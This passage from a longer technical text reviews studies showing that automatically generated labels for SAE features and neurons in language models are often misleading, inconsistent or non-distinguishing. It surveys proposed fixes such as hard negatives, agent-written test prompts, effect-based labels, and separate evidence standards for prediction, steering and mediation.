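Researchers had reason to distrust top-activating examples before anyone automated the labelling. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected 624,712 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten from each source that most activated a given neuron in BERT's last layer. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active when people asked what a song meant. In Wikipedia, it was most active on sentences that began with a date. In novels, the top sentences included several about people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

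A researcher with only one of these sources would have seen a clear pattern and chosen a misleading label. This problem was common, since a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences were chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random. Random directions in the activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of their sets.

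Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the space, and sentences close together tend to be alike. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often close together, so they have something in common even if the direction means nothing.

Some patterns did carry over between sources. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron in 27% of the word-neuron pairs tested, and 7.4% of pairs did so in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections. The experiment used neurons, and researchers adopted SAEs partly because neurons respond to unrelated things. But most SAE labels rest on the same kind of evidence, usually from a single collection of text.

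### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined automatically labelled SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. They first found one that worked well, a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

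A feature in layer 29 had almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Similarly, a feature labelled as being about Morocco responded to the letters "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

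They argue that such cases undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. The "coff" feature is better evidence against its label, because the inputs that activate it are consistent with its effect on the output. The label "words containing coff" would have fitted both experiments.

Another label left out the context that the feature depended on. The feature was labeled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but was inactive on the word "coffee" alone. It became active after "cup of" or "drank", even in "We drank poison". A different feature, labeled as detecting mentions of climate change, was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

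Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee. The researchers chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and compared how strongly the five features responded to them. The feature with the matching label had the strongest response on only two of the five lists. On the "cultural significance" terms, for example, the general coffee feature responded far more strongly than the feature with that label. Someone choosing among the five features for steering therefore could not rely on their labels.

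These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how many labels are wrong. Ronge and colleagues also found abstract features whose labels held up, including one for regret and mourning. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on the method for safety.

### How much a score depends on the draw

Filtering out bad labels by their scores works only if a feature gets roughly the same score each time it is scored. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this by scoring about 250 features per experiment while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the random draw of passages from it, the model that writes the label, or the label's wording.

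They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. If those differences contribute a variance of 0.03 and repeated scoring adds 0.01, reliability is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. They count that as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. The estimate can fall slightly below zero when there is no stable difference between features. The table shows their results for SAE features from Apertus-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. *Simulation* is the original correlation score. In *fuzzing*, the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the label. *Purity* measures whether high activations occur only on passages that fit the label.

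| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to any score except fuzzing, which suggests that the other scores depend on the label's meaning. Detection scores also held up when a different company's model wrote the labels and the scorer stayed the same. This is mild evidence against the worry that a good detection score requires the same model to write and score the labels.

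Every score was unreliable when new passages were drawn from the same collection. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as they would by chance. This instability is not visible in the averages. On a smaller model, individual features moved up and down the ranking across four text collections, while the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69.

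A feature's score may reasonably differ between kinds of text, since the feature might respond to one thing in computer code and another in encyclopaedia articles. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor reliability between two collections of general web text. Comparisons between SAE designs often rely on these scores, yet for simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

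Averaging over many draws would make the scores more consistent but not more accurate, because a label can get the same high score every time and still omit what the feature does. The study tested only whether the scores are consistent, which they must be to measure interpretability.

### One label for a hundred features

A label can be accurate and still not distinguish its feature from others, as "x1 and x2 are both on" fits both h1 and h2. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) looked for this problem in 722 SAE features from two small language models, using labels that people had written for an earlier study of circuits. There were only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features in 18 places in the models.

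We can measure how much a label narrows the choice of feature. Picking one of 722 equally likely features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. On average, a label supplied 6.65 bits and left 2.85 bits of uncertainty, which is like guessing among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

The usual scores cannot detect this, because two features with the same label that are active on the same test passages get identical scores, even if they differ in other ways. But in their notes on "plural nouns", the annotators described one feature as active in algebra, another as active in scientific writing and code, and others as predicting "are" or "were". A researcher who reports that a model uses "its plural noun feature" may therefore mean any of these.

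The sample probably exaggerates the problem. The earlier study was about grammatical agreement, so many of its features would naturally be for plurals. Some of the 101 may also repeat the same information at successive layers, which McCann accepts can be harmless. The exact percentages are uncertain because the counts for the two models don't add up to 722. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap even more than human ones, but hasn't measured this.

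### Testing labels on harder cases

The most direct fix is to test labels on *hard negatives*, inputs that resemble the activating ones but on which the feature should be inactive if the label is right. For "Arabic text", these would include Persian passages in a similar script and English passages about Cairo. A random sample of English would contain few of either. In the small network, we could test h1's label on the input 010, where the label implies that h1 is inactive but h1 is 1.

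According to McCann, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed that detection favours labels that are too broad, since a broad label fits all the activating passages and random passages rarely expose the mistake. Their method looks for similar passages that do expose it, and uses them to revise labels as well as score them. Han and colleagues instead keep several explanations of one feature, in case no single label is adequate.

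McCann proposes taking the negative examples from passages that activate other features. To score a label for feature f, researchers would find the eight features most often active on the same passages as f. For each of these, they would collect pairs of passages, one that activates only f and one that activates only the other feature. A scorer given f's label would have to say which passage activates f. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. The test could not compare h1 with h2, because no input activates h2 without also activating h1. It would take roughly 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection, and McCann has not yet tried it.

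An AI agent can write harder cases. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent proposes a label, then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs the prompts through the model, evaluates the label on seven measures and revises it, up to four times. One feature's original label was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature was responding to informal French. For another feature, the agent could not choose between code and medical research, and reported that the feature might have more than one meaning.

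Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often one of the revised labels ranked above the original:

| Model that wrote the labels | Features | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the original label is ranked against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The agent also uses the same seven measures to guide its revisions, so the final ranking is not an independent test. The French example is more persuasive than the percentages, because a reader can check it. To establish how much revision helps in general, researchers would need to compare the original label with one final label on passages the agent never used.

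### Labels based on effects

All of these repairs still concern what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead label features by their effects on the output, using two methods. The first, which takes less compute, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each possible next token. The feature should promote the tokens with the highest results and suppress those with the lowest. The second method amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model then summarises the tokens in a label.

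They tested these labels and ordinary ones on thousands of features from four language models. For the input test, another model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature, and separately with two random features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

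Ordinary labels did better on the input test and effect-based labels did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combination beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. One feature, for example, was active in passages about business and competition, and it promoted words about war. It seems to help produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to infer from either fact alone.

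In the small network, labels of this kind would distinguish the units. We could label h2 as active when both inputs are on and as lowering the output, which is one step in the counting account. We would label h3 as having no effect.

The output test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the two alternatives are random features. A label as broad as "coffee" would pass for every coffee feature in Ronge and colleagues' study that makes the model write about coffee. The second labelling method is still partly circular, because both the label and the texts that test it come from amplifying the feature. Amplification can also push a feature well beyond its normal values, where its effect may differ from its effect in ordinary text.

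### Predicting, steering and mediating

Even a label that passes both tests doesn't establish that the model uses the feature to make a decision. Lamsiyah and colleagues keep the claim that a feature *mediates* the model's own decision apart from the claims that it *predicts* a property or can *steer* it. When a model judges whether a review is positive, for example, a feature mediates the decision if the information that determines the answer passes through it. Their survey asks for different evidence for each claim, as well as for the label itself:

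| Claim about a feature | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The label describes it | Selected passages that activate it | Hard negatives, and comparison with similar features |
| It predicts a property | A correlation in the training data | New kinds of data, and comparison with a probe given the same examples |
| It can steer the output | A few successful examples | Comparison with simpler ways of steering, and a check for side effects |
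| It mediates a decision | Activity at the same time as the decision | Interventions that follow the information through later steps and test other routes |

A feature can meet one of these standards and fail another. The unit h3 predicts x3 perfectly but can't steer the output. The misleading direction in the copying network steers the output but doesn't carry the signal in a normal run. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention features that researchers have linked to reasoning. Amplifying such a feature might change how a model reasons even if the feature responds to phrases that often accompany reasoning, rather than to reasoning itself. Researchers can test for this by inserting those phrases where no reasoning is needed, or by rewording a piece of reasoning to remove them.

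The good coffee feature in layer 18 passed small tests of prediction and steering. To claim that it mediates the model's answers, Ronge and colleagues would have to show that the model uses the feature when it mentions coffee without steering. They could start by replacing the feature's value with the value it takes in a similar sentence about tea. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend changing the activation by the same amount in a random direction, to check that the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

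A test of the Arabic feature's label has to separate the language from the script. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite evidence that features associated with a language may track its writing system instead. A researcher could write Arabic sentences in Latin letters and see whether entry 4,817 stays active. If it doesn't, "Arabic script" would be a better label, but she would still need to test the feature on Persian and Urdu, which use versions of the same script. A feature that tracks the script might still predict Arabic text very well, because most text in the script could be Arabic, and it might still steer the model towards writing Arabic. To learn whether the feature mediates the choice of language for a reply, she would need to change it within its normal range and trace the effect through later layers. An unchanged reply would not show that the feature plays no part, because a second route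 might carry the same information.
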